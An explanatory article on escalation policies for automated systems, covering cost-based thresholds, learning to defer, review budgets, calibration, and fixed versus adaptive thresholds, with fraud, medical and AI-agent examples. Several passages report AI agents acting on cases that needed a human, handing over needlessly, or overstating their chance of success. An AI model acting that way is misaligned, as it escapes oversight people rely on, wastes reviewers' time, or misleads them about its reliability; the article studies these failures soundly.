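# Escalating decisions to humans: fixed and adaptive thresholds, and how to compare methods that ask at different rates

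## What does it mean for an automated system to escalate a decision?

Escalation means that an automated system hands a case to a person, who then decides it. Payment companies escalate suspicious transactions to fraud analysts. AI agents, which are programs that use language models to carry out tasks on their own, stop to ask their users before a risky step. Escalation is often such a system's main safety measure, but every escalated case takes somebody's time. Engineers have worked on rules for choosing which cases to escalate since the 1950s, and most of the vocabulary comes from pattern recognition and machine learning.

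For example, Radar, the fraud filter of the payment company Stripe, gives each card payment a risk score from 0 to 99. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, Radar blocks high-risk payments, those scoring 75 or more, by default. It lets elevated-risk payments, those scoring 65 to 74, through by default, but on some plans the merchant can have them queued for an employee to review. A sample payment in Stripe's documentation with a score of 23 goes through without review. The employee can approve a queued payment, refund it, or refund it and report it as fraud. According to Stripe's *Review payments*, the payment has usually been processed by then, so the employee is mostly deciding whether to refund it.

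Merchants have reasons to keep that queue short. *ARMS* (2020), a paper on managing the rules inside fraud systems, describes the same choice between accepting, declining and alerting an analyst. It notes that reviews are expensive because they need specialised knowledge, that analysts still get some of them wrong, and that legitimate buyers face friction.

### Acting, refusing, waiting and escalating

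Besides allowing, blocking and reviewing, a Radar rule can request 3DS authentication, an extra identity check on the cardholder. These actions correspond to four responses that almost any automated system can make to a doubtful case: act (allow), refuse (block), wait for more evidence (request 3DS), or escalate (review). People often treat the last three as the same because the system doesn't act in any of them, but only escalation uses a reviewer's time. A 3DS check may annoy the buyer, but it doesn't require an analyst.

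A refusal is also an automated decision, and it can be wrong. In *PixSim*, a simulator of Brazil's instant-payment system Pix, Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues (2026) assume that blocking a legitimate transfer causes harm equal to R$50 plus 2% of the amount. Setting this figure to zero would treat these mistakes as harmless.

For AI agents, the difference between refusing and asking matters even more. Developers commonly pair an agent with a guard model, which labels each proposed action safe or unsafe. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) object in *SAFETY SENTRY* that the "unsafe" label then covers both actions that nobody should approve and actions that are fine if the user meant them. Their guard chooses between executing, asking and refusing, and it asks when an action is admissible but its intent or target is unclear. The right choice can also depend on the user. Some of their test cases include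 a short user profile. A cautious profile requires confirmation before irreversible operations, while a permissive one approves recurring routine work in advance.

*Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies automatic repair of software made up of many small services. Its repair system can run a repair, escalate to the engineer on call, ask for more evidence, or deliberately do nothing. Escalating takes up the engineer's attention, and gathering evidence delays action while the fault persists.

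| Response | Card payments (Stripe) | Pix transfers (Zeimarani and colleagues) | Software repair (Dai and colleagues) | Agent actions (Chen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Allow | Pass | Run a repair | Execute |
| Refuse | Block | Block | Deliberately do nothing | Refuse |
| Wait for evidence | Request 3DS | – | Wait | – |
| Escalate | Review | Alert | Escalate | Ask |

A system can escalate a decision that no human ends up making. For example, a Brazilian bank may hold a suspicious Pix transfer for up to 30 minutes by day and 60 at night. In the simulator, if no analyst resolves a held transfer by the deadline, it settles by default and cannot be reversed. That transfer should count as an automated decision, even if it was logged as an escalation.

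### The parts of an escalation policy

An escalation policy combines an automated decision, a score, a threshold and a reviewer. The automated decision is what the system would do if it could not ask a reviewer. For example, Radar allows card payments with elevated risk by default. Telling what the reviewer changed requires knowing the automated decision, which is easy to forget once a case has gone to a person.

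The score is the number the system uses to rank cases for escalation. Often it is the system's estimated chance of being right, so cases with low scores go to a human. A fraud score instead indicates how likely a payment is to be fraudulent. A payment that scores 92 is probably fraudulent and one that scores 23 is probably fine, so the system escalates the doubtful cases between two cut-offs.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can decline to answer, distinguishes two sources of doubt, ambiguity and novelty. In an ambiguous case, the available information does not settle the answer, or the model is too simple to capture the pattern. A novel case is unlike anything in the training data. A filter placed in front of the model can catch novel cases by comparing them with the training data, without using any information about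 the model. Catching ambiguous cases requires a measure of confidence based on the model's output, and works only as well as that measure.

The threshold is the cut-off on the score. Radar's defaults of 65 and 75 are fixed thresholds, the same for every payment. An adaptive threshold changes with context, such as the stakes or how busy the reviewers are. Merchants can also write rules that bypass the score. One example in Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules* sends every prepaid-card payment above 1,000 US dollars to review because of the kind of payment it is, regardless of how doubtful that particular payment looks.

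A system can have an escalation threshold that nobody set. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave language models a prediction task and a stated accuracy for the prediction, then asked each model whether to implement its answer or escalate. They used the replies to estimate the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, two models from the same family. A company that swapped one for the other would change its escalation policy, quite possibly without noticing.

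A human reviewer decides each escalated case, and reviewers make mistakes too. In the Pix simulator, Zeimarani and colleagues assume that an analyst stops 85% of fraudulent transfers from hijacked accounts, but only 55% of those in which a scammer persuaded the victim to pay. The second kind is harder to detect because the victim really did authorise the transfer, whereas a hijacked account leaves traces on the device. The analysts also refuse 3% of the legitimate transfers they see. No public data support these numbers, but they are a better starting point than the common assumption that the reviewer's answer is correct.

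### How often to ask, and the two ways of getting it wrong

The escalation rate is the share of all cases that the system escalates. Coverage is the remaining share, which the system decides automatically, including automatic refusals. If a filter sends 300 of 10,000 payments to analysts, its escalation rate is 3% and its coverage is 97%.

Real rates can be much higher. Merchants surveyed for Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026) manually screened an average of 21% of orders, down from 25% in 2024, and declined an average of 18% of those they screened. Multiplying the two averages suggests that people review 21 of every 100 orders and decline about 4.

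Some of the other 17 reviews were surely a waste, but we can't tell how many from these figures, because they don't include what an automated system would have done with the same orders. A review saved a sale if the system would have blocked the order, and changed nothing if the system would have let it through.

A policy can fail by over-asking, which means escalating a case the system should have decided itself, or by under-asking, which means letting the system decide a case that should have gone to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju describe the extremes as an agent that never escalates when unsure, which will spread its errors at scale, and an agent that always escalates, which saves no one any work.

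Chen and colleagues measure the two mistakes as rates. The over-ask rate is the probability that the guard asks when executing was correct, and the under-ask rate is the probability that it executes when asking was correct. The rates have different denominators, so a guard can do well on one and very badly on the other. The language model DeepSeek-V3, for example, had an over-ask rate of only 3.7% on their test, mainly because it rarely asked, but its under-ask rate was above 57%.

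The same two errors occur in robotics. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how models respond to risk when they control physical systems, includes cases where the machine could recover by itself and cases that call for human intervention. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B chose to recover by itself in 84.9% of the cases that needed a human. Claude-Opus-5.5 largely avoided that mistake, but handed control to a human in 22.2% of the cases where it could have recovered by itself.

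Researchers use different standards for when a system should escalate, so a figure for over-asking means little unless the reader knows which standard was used. Chen and colleagues rely on labels. Two language models annotated each action under a written scheme, and the authors settled disagreements and then checked the whole test set themselves. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju compare expected costs, so escalating is right when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of the human's time. A third, harsher standard is hindsight, which counts an escalation as needless if the automated decision would have been correct, even when nobody could have known that beforehand.

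### From the reject option to learning to defer

The idea began with machines that read print. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, applied statistical decision theory to reading smudged or noisy characters. His design had a channel for each character and one more for rejection, so the machine could reject a character instead of naming it. Chow offered two ways to choose the best design. One assigns a weight to each consequence and minimises the expected loss. The other fixes how often the machine may reject and minimises errors under that limit. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), he gave the optimum rule for rejecting and described a system's performance by the trade-off between its errors and its rejections, rather than by error rate alone.

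*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes how later work split along the lines of Chow's two criteria. Research on the reject option usually applies a fixed penalty for each rejected case, while selective classification limits the share of cases the model may reject. Neither approach accounts for whether whoever handles a rejected case decides it correctly.

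Learning to defer accounts for the person who receives the deferred cases. In Mozannar and Sontag's version, one function makes predictions and another assigns each case to the classifier or a human expert. The system's total loss includes both the classifier's mistakes and the expert's. If the loss from deferring is constant, the problem reduces to the older reject option. When the expert can err, the classifier's uncertainty is not a sufficient reason to defer, because a case that is hard for the model can be even harder for the expert. The expert may also have information that the model lacks, such as records that privacy rules keep out of its data.

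In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) tested how much a good division of cases between doctors and an algorithm could reduce errors. They used photographs of the retina, from which doctors diagnose an eye disease caused by diabetes. Doctors alone had an error rate of roughly 5.5%, and an algorithm alone had 4%. Giving some photographs to the algorithm and the rest to doctors lowered the error rate to roughly 3.5%, so escalating some cases helped even though the algorithm was more accurate on average. The algorithm made no errors on about 40% of the cases and did far worse than its average on a small set. Part of the gain came from using the doctors' freed effort to get several judgements on each remaining photograph, so a clinic that automated the easy cases and cut its staff to match should not expect the same result.

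Practitioners have found learning to defer hard to apply in its original form. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, write that existing research neglects the unequal costs of different errors and the limits on how much work people can do, and that it requires a human prediction for every training case. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) explains why a fraud team cannot supply those predictions. The team's analysts see only a small fraction of purchases, mostly ones on which the model was unsure, so the record of their decisions is a skewed sample that omits the purchases the system decided on its own.

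### Two questions

The right threshold for escalating a decision depends on how harmful an error is compared with the use of a reviewer's time, and on whether either of those changes from case to case or hour to hour.

The second question is how to tell whether one policy is better than another that asks more or less often. In the *EmbodiSafety* tests, additional training stopped a small model from attempting recovery when a human was needed, but it also raised needless handovers from 7.1% to 55.6% of the recoverable cases. The model's overall decision accuracy improved, but this doesn't show whether it had become better at telling recoverable cases from those that needed a human or had mostly learned to hand over more. The answer can depend on whether one counts errors among the automated decisions, among all cases, or in the final outcomes after the humans have decided.

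## When is it worth asking a human?

Asking is worth it when the errors a reviewer would prevent cost more than the reviewer's time. For a single case, four numbers determine this: the chance b that the system's own decision is right, the chance q that the reviewer's decision is right, the cost L of a wrong decision, and the cost g of asking.

If the system acts alone, it is wrong with probability 1 − b, so the expected cost is (1 − b)L. If it escalates, the company pays g for certain and still risks a mistake by the reviewer, which adds (1 − q)L. Escalating is cheaper when

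g + (1 − q)L < (1 − b)L

Dividing by L and rearranging gives the rule. Escalate when

b < q − g/L

The threshold is the reviewer's reliability minus the cost of asking, expressed as a fraction of the cost of an error.

Suppose a wrong decision costs $100, a review costs $5, and the reviewer is right 95% of the time. The threshold is then 0.95 − 5/100 = 0.90. If the system has an 85% chance of being right, acting alone costs $15 on average. Escalating costs $10 on average, $5 for the reviewer's time and $5 for the reviewer's mistakes, so the system should ask. If it has a 92% chance of being right, acting alone costs $8 on average, so it should not ask.

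| | L | g | q | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | $100 | $5 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Costlier errors | $1,000 | $5 | 0.95 | 0.945 |
| Cheaper errors | $20 | $5 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Cheaper reviews | $100 | $1 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Costlier reviews | $100 | $20 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Perfect reviewer | $100 | $5 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Weaker reviewer | $100 | $5 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Making errors ten times as costly raises the threshold only from 0.90 to 0.945. The threshold never exceeds 0.95, however costly errors are, because above 0.95 the reviewer is more likely to be wrong than the system. If the reviewer is right 80% of the time, a system that is right 85% of the time should act alone whatever the stakes. A $5 review is never worth buying when an error costs $5 or less.

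DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju use the same rule but assume a perfect reviewer, which makes the threshold 1 − g/L. If the reviewer is right only 95% of the time, their threshold is 0.95 when it should be 0.90, and the company loses money on every case it escalates between those two values.

The rule also uses the same L for every mistake, whoever makes it. Raghu and colleagues consider a planner who counts an algorithm's errors more heavily, perhaps because they are harder to notice and correct. If an automated error costs $200 and a reviewer's error still costs $100, the threshold in the example rises to 0.95. Even with a very heavy weight, the planner could still automate the retina photographs on which their algorithm made no errors.

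In practice g rises when reviewers are busy, and q is hard to measure.

### Why the most doubtful cases may not be the best ones to escalate

So far q has been the same for every case. But some cases are harder for reviewers than others, and these are often the same ones that are hard for the system.

A system should rank cases by how much review would lower the chance of an error, rather than by its own uncertainty. Suppose an error costs $100 and asking a reviewer costs $5. In one case, the system would be wrong 40% of the time and the reviewer 38%, so review is worth $2, for a net loss of $3. In another, the system would be wrong 15% of the time and the reviewer 2%, so review is worth $13, for a net gain of $8. If the system can escalate only one case and ranks by its own uncertainty, it escalates the first and loses $3 when it could have gained $8.

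*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) gives an example of how far q can vary. A small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, could hand its tasks to the larger 7B version, and the mathematics is the same as for handing them to a person. The larger model solved 80.9% of the 257 tasks overall, but only 54 of the 97 (55.7%) that the smaller one failed. Its success rate on the tasks that the smaller model could already do works out at about 96%. Putting the 80.9% average into the rule would therefore overstate the benefit of escalating the tasks that the smaller model fails.

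Estimating the reviewer's error on each case takes extra work. For the algorithm, Raghu and colleagues could start from a simple measure of uncertainty that is highest when the predicted probability is near one half. They had nothing comparable for the doctors, so they trained a separate model to predict where doctors would go wrong. Using separate predictors for the two error rates worked better than using the simple measure, which itself worked better than full automation.

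Mozannar and Sontag object to comparing two separately trained estimates because the classifier never adapts to the expert. In their example, the expert handles the larger of two groups perfectly, and a simple classifier trained on both groups does badly on both. It would be better to fit the classifier to the smaller group, leaving the larger one to the expert.

Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, measured this effect in a small simulation. A model trained to handle every case had an average squared error of 0.0053 alone and 0.0020 with the best escalation rule for it. Training a second model together with its escalation rule reduced the error to 0.0009. When they paired the second model with the first model's rule, the error rose to 0.0031. A company that retrains its model should therefore expect to refit the escalation rule too.

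### When reviewers can take only so many cases

Many teams have an escalation budget, such as a queue that can hold 3% of payments. Okati and colleagues proved what the best policy is under such a limit. Take any fixed model and let k be the largest share of cases that may go to humans. The best policy escalates a case when

expected model loss − expected human loss > t

where t is a single cut-off for all cases. If the limit is loose enough not to matter, t is zero. Otherwise t is just high enough to keep the escalated share within k.

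The proof replaces the limit on escalations with a penalty for each one (a Lagrange multiplier), and the cut-off t is the size of that penalty. A case is escalated if it gains more than t from review, so there is no need to compare it with other cases. If too many cases pass, t goes up.

For example, suppose review would save $13, $9, $6 and $2 on four payments and lose $4 on a fifth, and there is time for two reviews. A charge per review of at least $6 but less than $9 limits review to the two payments with the largest savings. A third review would save another $6, so the limit of two is too low if the manager can buy another review for less than that.

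This price adds to the ordinary cost of asking. If g is counted as part of the human loss, the threshold on the system's chance of being right becomes q − (g + t)/L. With the starting values and a t of $10, the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.80. The system then decides cases between 0.80 and 0.90 itself, although each would have been worth reviewing if there had been enough review capacity.

The rule of escalating only cases whose gain exceeds a threshold can fail when cases tie. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (Charusaie and Samadi, 2024) describes a reviewer who is always right and a system that has a 50% chance of being right on every case. Every escalation then gains the same amount, and the threshold equals that amount, so the rule escalates nothing and the budget goes unused. Escalating randomly chosen cases up to the limit fixes this,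 and with a 20% budget it lowers the error rate from 50% to 40%. Real systems can have the same problem when their scores are coarse, for instance when a language model gives 95% as its confidence on almost every case.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody can apply the theorem exactly. It requires the expected loss of the model and of the human on each case, but neither the right answer nor the human's answer is known when deciding whether to escalate. Okati and colleagues had both answers for their training cases, so they could rank those cases by the actual difference in loss between the model and the human. They then fitted a second model to predict which new cases the ideal policy would escalate.

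They tested this on 24,783 tweets, which several people had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, and on 10,000 galaxy images. Across the limits they tried, their method reached the lowest error on both datasets, at a limit of 80% for the tweets and 60% for the galaxies. Those limits probably make the humans look better than they were, because the correct label was defined as the one most labellers had chosen, which gave a human drawn from the same group an advantage.

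Teams that want to learn such a rule from their own history should record whether the system was right and whether the reviewer was right, not just which of them should have handled the case. Charusaie and Samadi prove that the single label loses information. For example, a team might have two streams of cases, with the cases within each stream indistinguishable from one another. In the first, the reviewer is always right and the system is right two thirds of the time, so every case should go to the reviewer. In the second, the system is also right two thirds of the time, but the reviewer is right only on the remaining third, so no case should go to the reviewer. Labelling a case "escalate" whenever only the reviewer was right would mark a third of the cases in both streams, so the labels can't show which stream to escalate.

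### Waiting for more evidence

An AI agent working through a long task gets new evidence as it goes and can ask for help at any point. Shaikh treats this as an optimal-stopping problem, which means deciding when to stop observing and act. A junior model writes an answer in steps, with a small penalty for each step. After each step, it updates its estimate of how likely the finished answer is to be right, then either continues or permanently hands over the task.

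The simplest rule compares handing over to a human now with finishing alone. Finishing alone incurs the cost of the remaining steps, so the rule adds that cost, divided by L, to the threshold. In the earlier example, 40 remaining steps at $0.20 each would raise the threshold from 0.90 to 0.98, and it would gradually fall back to 0.90 by the end.

This rule escalates too early because it ignores the option of taking another step before deciding. Suppose the system has an 88% chance of being right, acting has an expected cost of $12, and escalating costs $10. The basic rule says to escalate. But suppose one more step costs $1 and will move the estimate to either 98% or 78%, with equal probability. At 98% the system acts, at an expected cost of $2. At 78% it escalates, at $10. The average is $6, or $7 including the extra step, which is $3 less than escalating immediately. The estimate still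 averages 88%, so the saving comes entirely from being able to act in one case and escalate in the other.

We can find the best policy by working backwards from the last step, where the basic rule applies. At each earlier step, the system compares the loss from escalating now with the loss from taking another step plus the expected loss from choosing well afterwards. Shaikh proves that this gives a threshold for each step. The proof assumes that the evidence from each step is independent of the evidence from the others given the final outcome, which isn't true of real text.

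The thresholds can rise or fall. In a simulation with a small penalty for each of its 40 steps, they rose slowly from 0.02 to 0.08 and then jumped to 0.75 at the end, when no more evidence could arrive. With a penalty ten times as large, the threshold was close to 1 for the first 20 steps, fell to about 0.20 near step 37 and rose again to about 0.30. Shaikh retracts an earlier draft's claim that thresholds always rise.

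In the simulation with a small penalty per step, the rule that ignores waiting escalated 68% of cases and got 93.4% right. The best policy, found by working backwards, changes its threshold at every step. It escalated 40% of cases and got 96.0% right, with a lower total penalty. A single constant threshold, chosen by trying many values, did almost as well, getting 95.8% right with the same total penalty as the best policy.

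The test on real models used only a constant threshold. The small Qwen model solved 62.3% of the tasks alone. With a threshold of 0.5, it handed 37% of them to the larger model, on average 29% of the way through its answer, and the pair solved 74.7%. Reaching about 75% this way took 30.2% fewer generated tokens (pieces of text) than letting the small model finish every answer before deciding whether to hand over the task. That figure counts both models' tokens equally, so it leaves out any extra compute the larger model uses per token. The test covers one run of a single pair of models on one set of tasks.

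The tokens saved by asking early matter little when the helper is a person, because a few seconds of computing cost almost nothing compared with a reviewer's time. An agent that can ask a human should therefore usually gather its evidence first, unless the delay does harm, as when a fault is still taking down a service.

Waiting also helps only if the later evidence is informative, as it was in Shaikh's test. Given one task the small model would solve and one it would fail, the running estimate ranked them correctly 51% of the time at the start, close to guessing, and 76% at the end. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, got less encouraging results when they asked models directly for estimates during long software tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 grew less confident on 97% of the tasks as work progressed, but its confidence fell by almost the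 same amount on tasks it went on to solve and tasks it failed. Between a quarter and three quarters of the way through, its ability to tell them apart fell from 62% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 49% to 64%.

### What a miscalibrated score costs

The rule works only if b is a real probability. A score is calibrated if, among the cases scored at 90%, the system gets 90% right. If the score is always 10 points too high, a threshold of 0.90 on the score is really a threshold of 0.80 on the true probability. In the running example, a case the system has an 82% chance of getting right is then scored at 92%, so the system acts, at an expected cost of $18 instead of the $10 for asking a human.

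According to Shaikh, if the threshold is set where acting and escalating cost the same, this loss per case is on average at most L times the average gap between the estimated and the true chance of being right. If an error costs $100 and the average gap is 5 percentage points, the average loss is at most $5 per case. It is usually less, because a wrong estimate adds cost only when it and the true chance fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

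Shaikh concludes that effort should go into calibration before the decision rule, but this holds only once the threshold is roughly right. In one of the paper's own examples, the proper threshold is 0.75 but the system uses 0.50. An estimate that is off by only 2 percentage points, 0.51 where the truth is 0.49, then causes a loss equal to 26% of that from a full error.

Confident mistakes are the most damaging kind. When Shaikh's simulation made 30% of the failing cases look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The escalation rate also fell, from 47% to 37%, so anyone watching only that rate would have thought the system was improving.

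Current AI agents are badly overconfident. Kaddour and colleagues had models review finished attempts at 100 software tasks and estimate the chance that each was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but 35% of the attempts were correct. The averages were 77% against 22% for Gemini 3 Pro and 61% against 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) found a smaller gap for a more recent large model, GLM-5.2, which overestimated its success rate on command-line tasks by 13 points. Qwen3.5-9B, a model small enough to run on a consumer device, overestimated its own by 38 points. On one task, both models estimated an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

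An average can hide these errors. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred from GPT-5-mini's escalations that it estimated its accuracy at 80% on average, close to the true 78%. But the estimate was as much as 38 points too low on some loan decisions and up to 27 points too high on some judgements of toxic comments. With one threshold for both tasks, the model would escalate far too often on loans and too rarely on comments.

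A consistent bias is easy to correct by comparing past scores with past results. Kaddour and colleagues did this for GPT-5.2-Codex and cut its average calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. The correction did not improve its ability to tell good attempts from bad ones, which stayed at 58%, not far above guessing. After such a correction, most scores would be near 0.35, so a threshold of 0.90 would escalate nearly everything. Shaikh therefore recommends judging scores by the Brier score, which penalises both poor calibration and failure to separate good attempts from bad ones. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure).

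How much calibration matters depends on how a team sets its escalation threshold. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents' stated confidence is useful for ranking cases but needs correcting before it can be read as a probability. A team that sets its threshold from costs needs those probabilities, but one that always escalates the lowest-scoring 5% needs only the ranking, as long as its reviewers are about equally good on all cases.

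Training can improve the ranking too. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent for stating confidence that matched how its tasks turned out. The agent got better at recognising early which tasks it would fail, but not which of several attempts at the same task would fail. Such a confidence score can help decide which kinds of task to escalate, but it may miss a routine task that has gone wrong this time.

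Applying the rule is much easier than estimating the accuracy it depends on. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B to read a stated accuracy, work out the expected cost of acting and decide whether to escalate. It chose correctly almost every time, including on a type of decision it had not trained on. When they removed the stated accuracy, the model made up a figure, typically between 75% and 85%, then did the arithmetic correctly. With errors four times as costly as reviews, which puts the threshold at 75% accuracy, it then chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

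## What does an adaptive threshold do that a fixed one cannot?

An adaptive threshold can respond to information the score leaves out, such as how serious an error would be in a particular case or a recent drop in the model's accuracy. Whether that makes it better than a fixed threshold depends on what the fixed one holds constant, because people use "fixed" to mean three different things.

A fixed cut-off escalates every case that scores below a set number, such as 0.90. A fixed escalation rate sends a set share of cases to reviewers, such as the lowest-scoring 10%, so the cut-off is the score that separates that share from the rest (a quantile of the scores). A fixed error target limits the selective error rate, which is the share of automated decisions that are wrong. The system escalates as few cases as it can while staying within that limit.

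Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that starting from a cost, a rate or an error target leads to the same kind of rule if every rejection has the same cost. The system ranks cases by expected loss, rejects those above a single cut-off and, if necessary, chooses at random among cases exactly on it. So while conditions stay the same, a team can start from any of the three and end up with the same cut-off.

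### What happens when conditions change

Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases a day. It is right on 98% of the 600 easy cases, 95% of the 300 medium ones and 70% of the 100 hard ones, and its confidence scores match these percentages. A cut-off of 0.90 escalates the 100 hard cases and leaves 27 errors among the 900 automated decisions, which is 3%. An escalation rate of 10% or an error target of 3% would select the same cases.

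The table shows three changes to this system. In the first, the cases get harder, with 400 easy, 400 medium and 200 hard. In the other two, the mix of cases stays the same but the model becomes overconfident. In the second, all its scores are inflated, so that even hard cases score 92%, though still below the others. In the third, its accuracy on medium cases falls to 85%, but it still scores them at 95%.

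| Share escalated, selective error rate | Ordinary day | Harder cases | Inflated scores | Hidden errors on medium cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off of 0.90 | 10%, 3.0% | 20%, 3.5% | 0%, 5.7% | 10%, 6.3% |
| Fixed rate of 10% | 10%, 3.0% | 10%, 6.4% | 10%, 3.0% | 10%, 6.3% |
| Error target of 3% | 10%, 3.0% | 40%, 3.0% | 10%, 3.0% | 35%, 3.0% |

When cases get harder, the fixed cut-off doubles the reviewers' work, and the fixed rate more than doubles the error rate. With the costs used earlier (an error costs $100, a review costs $5 and the reviewer is right 95% of the time), the fixed cut-off is the best of the three if the reviewers can keep up. The fixed rate leaves 100 hard cases unreviewed, and reviewing them would have saved $20 each. The error target sends 200 medium cases to reviewers who are no more accurate on them than the system, which wastes $5 a case.

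Inflated scores reverse which of the two methods does better. The fixed cut-off stops escalating altogether, while the fixed rate works as before because inflation doesn't change the ranking. Hidden errors are worse, because neither the cut-off nor the rate responds to them, and the escalation rate stays at 10%, which looks reassuring. Only the error target responds, and the bottom row of the table holds only if somebody knows the true error rates.

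American hospitals had the volume problem in 2020. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) studied a program that alerts staff when a patient's risk score for sepsis reaches a cut-off (6 in their analysis). Between the third week before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases and the third week after, the number of patients fell by 35%, but alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained. Many of the extra alerts may have been right, since hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker, but the study didn't measure accuracy. An adaptive threshold that kept the share of patients with alerts at its earlier level of 9% would have produced only about 600 alerts a day, even though the patients were sicker.

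A cut-off that just meets an error target on past data may also miss it on new data, because test results vary by chance. A system with a true error rate of 3%, for example, has about a 5% chance of getting 100 test cases in a row right. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in software that identifies molecules from mass spectra. For each possible cut-off, the method uses the errors in a test set to calculate a plausible upper limit on the true error rate. It then picks the cut-off that accepts the most cases while keeping that limit below the target. The true error rate will then be below the target with a chosen probability, but only if new cases come from the same source as the test cases. The cut-off is still fixed, so it won't adjust if the model gets worse.

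### Every adaptive threshold is a fixed threshold on another score

Suppose a system escalates when its score s is below a threshold τ(c) that depends on the context c. The condition s < τ(c) is the same as

s − τ(c) < 0

so the system has a fixed threshold of zero on a new score, s − τ(c). This works for any adaptive threshold. The dispute over fixed and adaptive thresholds is therefore mostly a dispute about what information should go into the score.

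The rule from the previous section, b < q − g/L, is an example. It can be rewritten as (q − b)L − g > 0, where the left side is the net benefit of a review in dollars. A single threshold of zero on net benefit then replaces the earlier thresholds of 0.945 and 0.70 for errors costing $1,000 and $20.

Adapting to context therefore helps only if the context carries information about errors or costs that the score lacks. If a score of 0.85 means an 85% chance of being right in every context, and the costs and reviewers don't change either, the best threshold stays the same. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a calibrated score with constant costs has exactly one best threshold, so moving away from it only adds cost. If the score's bias differs between tasks, as with the loans and toxic comments described earlier, a team can get the same result by using two thresholds or by calibrating the score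 separately for each task.

Context matters a great deal in breast screening, where an AI program's scores can vary with the make of the machine. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial program on 22,673 Swiss mammograms. The program scores each one from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more suspicious images. For cancers that radiologists had found at screening, the median score was 75 on Siemens machines, 74 on GE machines and only 28 on Philips machines.

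A single cut-off of 23 flagged 18.6% of the mammograms, including 99 of the 115 cancers found at screening. Separate cut-offs of 37 for Siemens, 30 for GE and 16 for Philips flagged 12.7%, including 101 of those cancers. The two extra cancers could easily be due to chance, but the drop in flagged mammograms is too large to be. The researchers had too few cancers to split the data, so they chose and tested the cut-offs on the same mammograms. This probably favours the separate cut-offs, which have three numbers to fit instead of one.

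Even with separate cut-offs, the program missed 8 of the 33 cancers found at screening on Philips machines. A new threshold changes how many cases the system escalates, but it can't correct a score that ranks them poorly.

### The gain without extra escalations

A team can measure the value of adapting by holding the total number of escalations constant and moving some from one context to another. Suppose there are two contexts, A and B. Let L be the cost of an error in each, and let e be the number of errors prevented by the last escalation there, meaning the least useful one. Moving one escalation from B to A changes the total savings by

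L(A) × e(A) − L(B) × e(B)

If this is positive, the move is worth making, and if it is negative, the opposite move is. In the best allocation, the last escalation is therefore worth the same in every context, except where a context has no cases left to escalate or none worth escalating.

For example, suppose an escalation prevents 0.2 errors in either context, but an error causes a loss of 10 units in A and 1 unit in B. The last escalation prevents a loss of 2 units in A and 0.2 in B. Moving 50 escalations from B to A prevents 100 more units of loss in A and 10 fewer in B, a net gain of 90. Reviewers handle as many cases as before and prevent the same number of errors, so a team that counted only errors would see no improvement.

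The gain shrinks as more escalations move from B to A, because A has fewer doubtful cases left to review and B has more. It reaches zero when, for example, the last escalation prevents 0.03 errors in A and 0.3 in B. A context where errors do less harm should therefore still get some reviews, for its most doubtful cases.

The mammography figures show that, under a single cut-off, the last escalations can be much more useful for one manufacturer's images than for another's. Switching to separate cut-offs flagged about 200 more Philips mammograms and caught four more of the cancers found at screening, or one for every 50 extra mammograms. It flagged about 1,250 fewer Siemens mammograms and missed two more cancers, or one for every 620 or so, and it flagged about 280 fewer GE mammograms without missing any more. These ratios are rough because they are based on only six cancers, but a programme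 with a fixed amount of radiologists' time would clearly want to spend more of it on the Philips images.

### Adjusting the threshold after each case

Conditions can change in ways nobody anticipated, so some systems adjust the threshold as they go. The simplest version tracks a target escalation rate. After each case, it applies the update

new threshold = old threshold + γ × (target rate − a)

where a is 1 if the system escalated the case and 0 if it didn't, and γ is a small step size. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.01, each escalation lowers the threshold by 0.009 and each automated decision raises it by 0.001. The movements cancel out when one case in ten goes to a reviewer. This update needs no information about who was right, so it is easy to run, but it has the same weakness as any fixed rate when the cases get harder.

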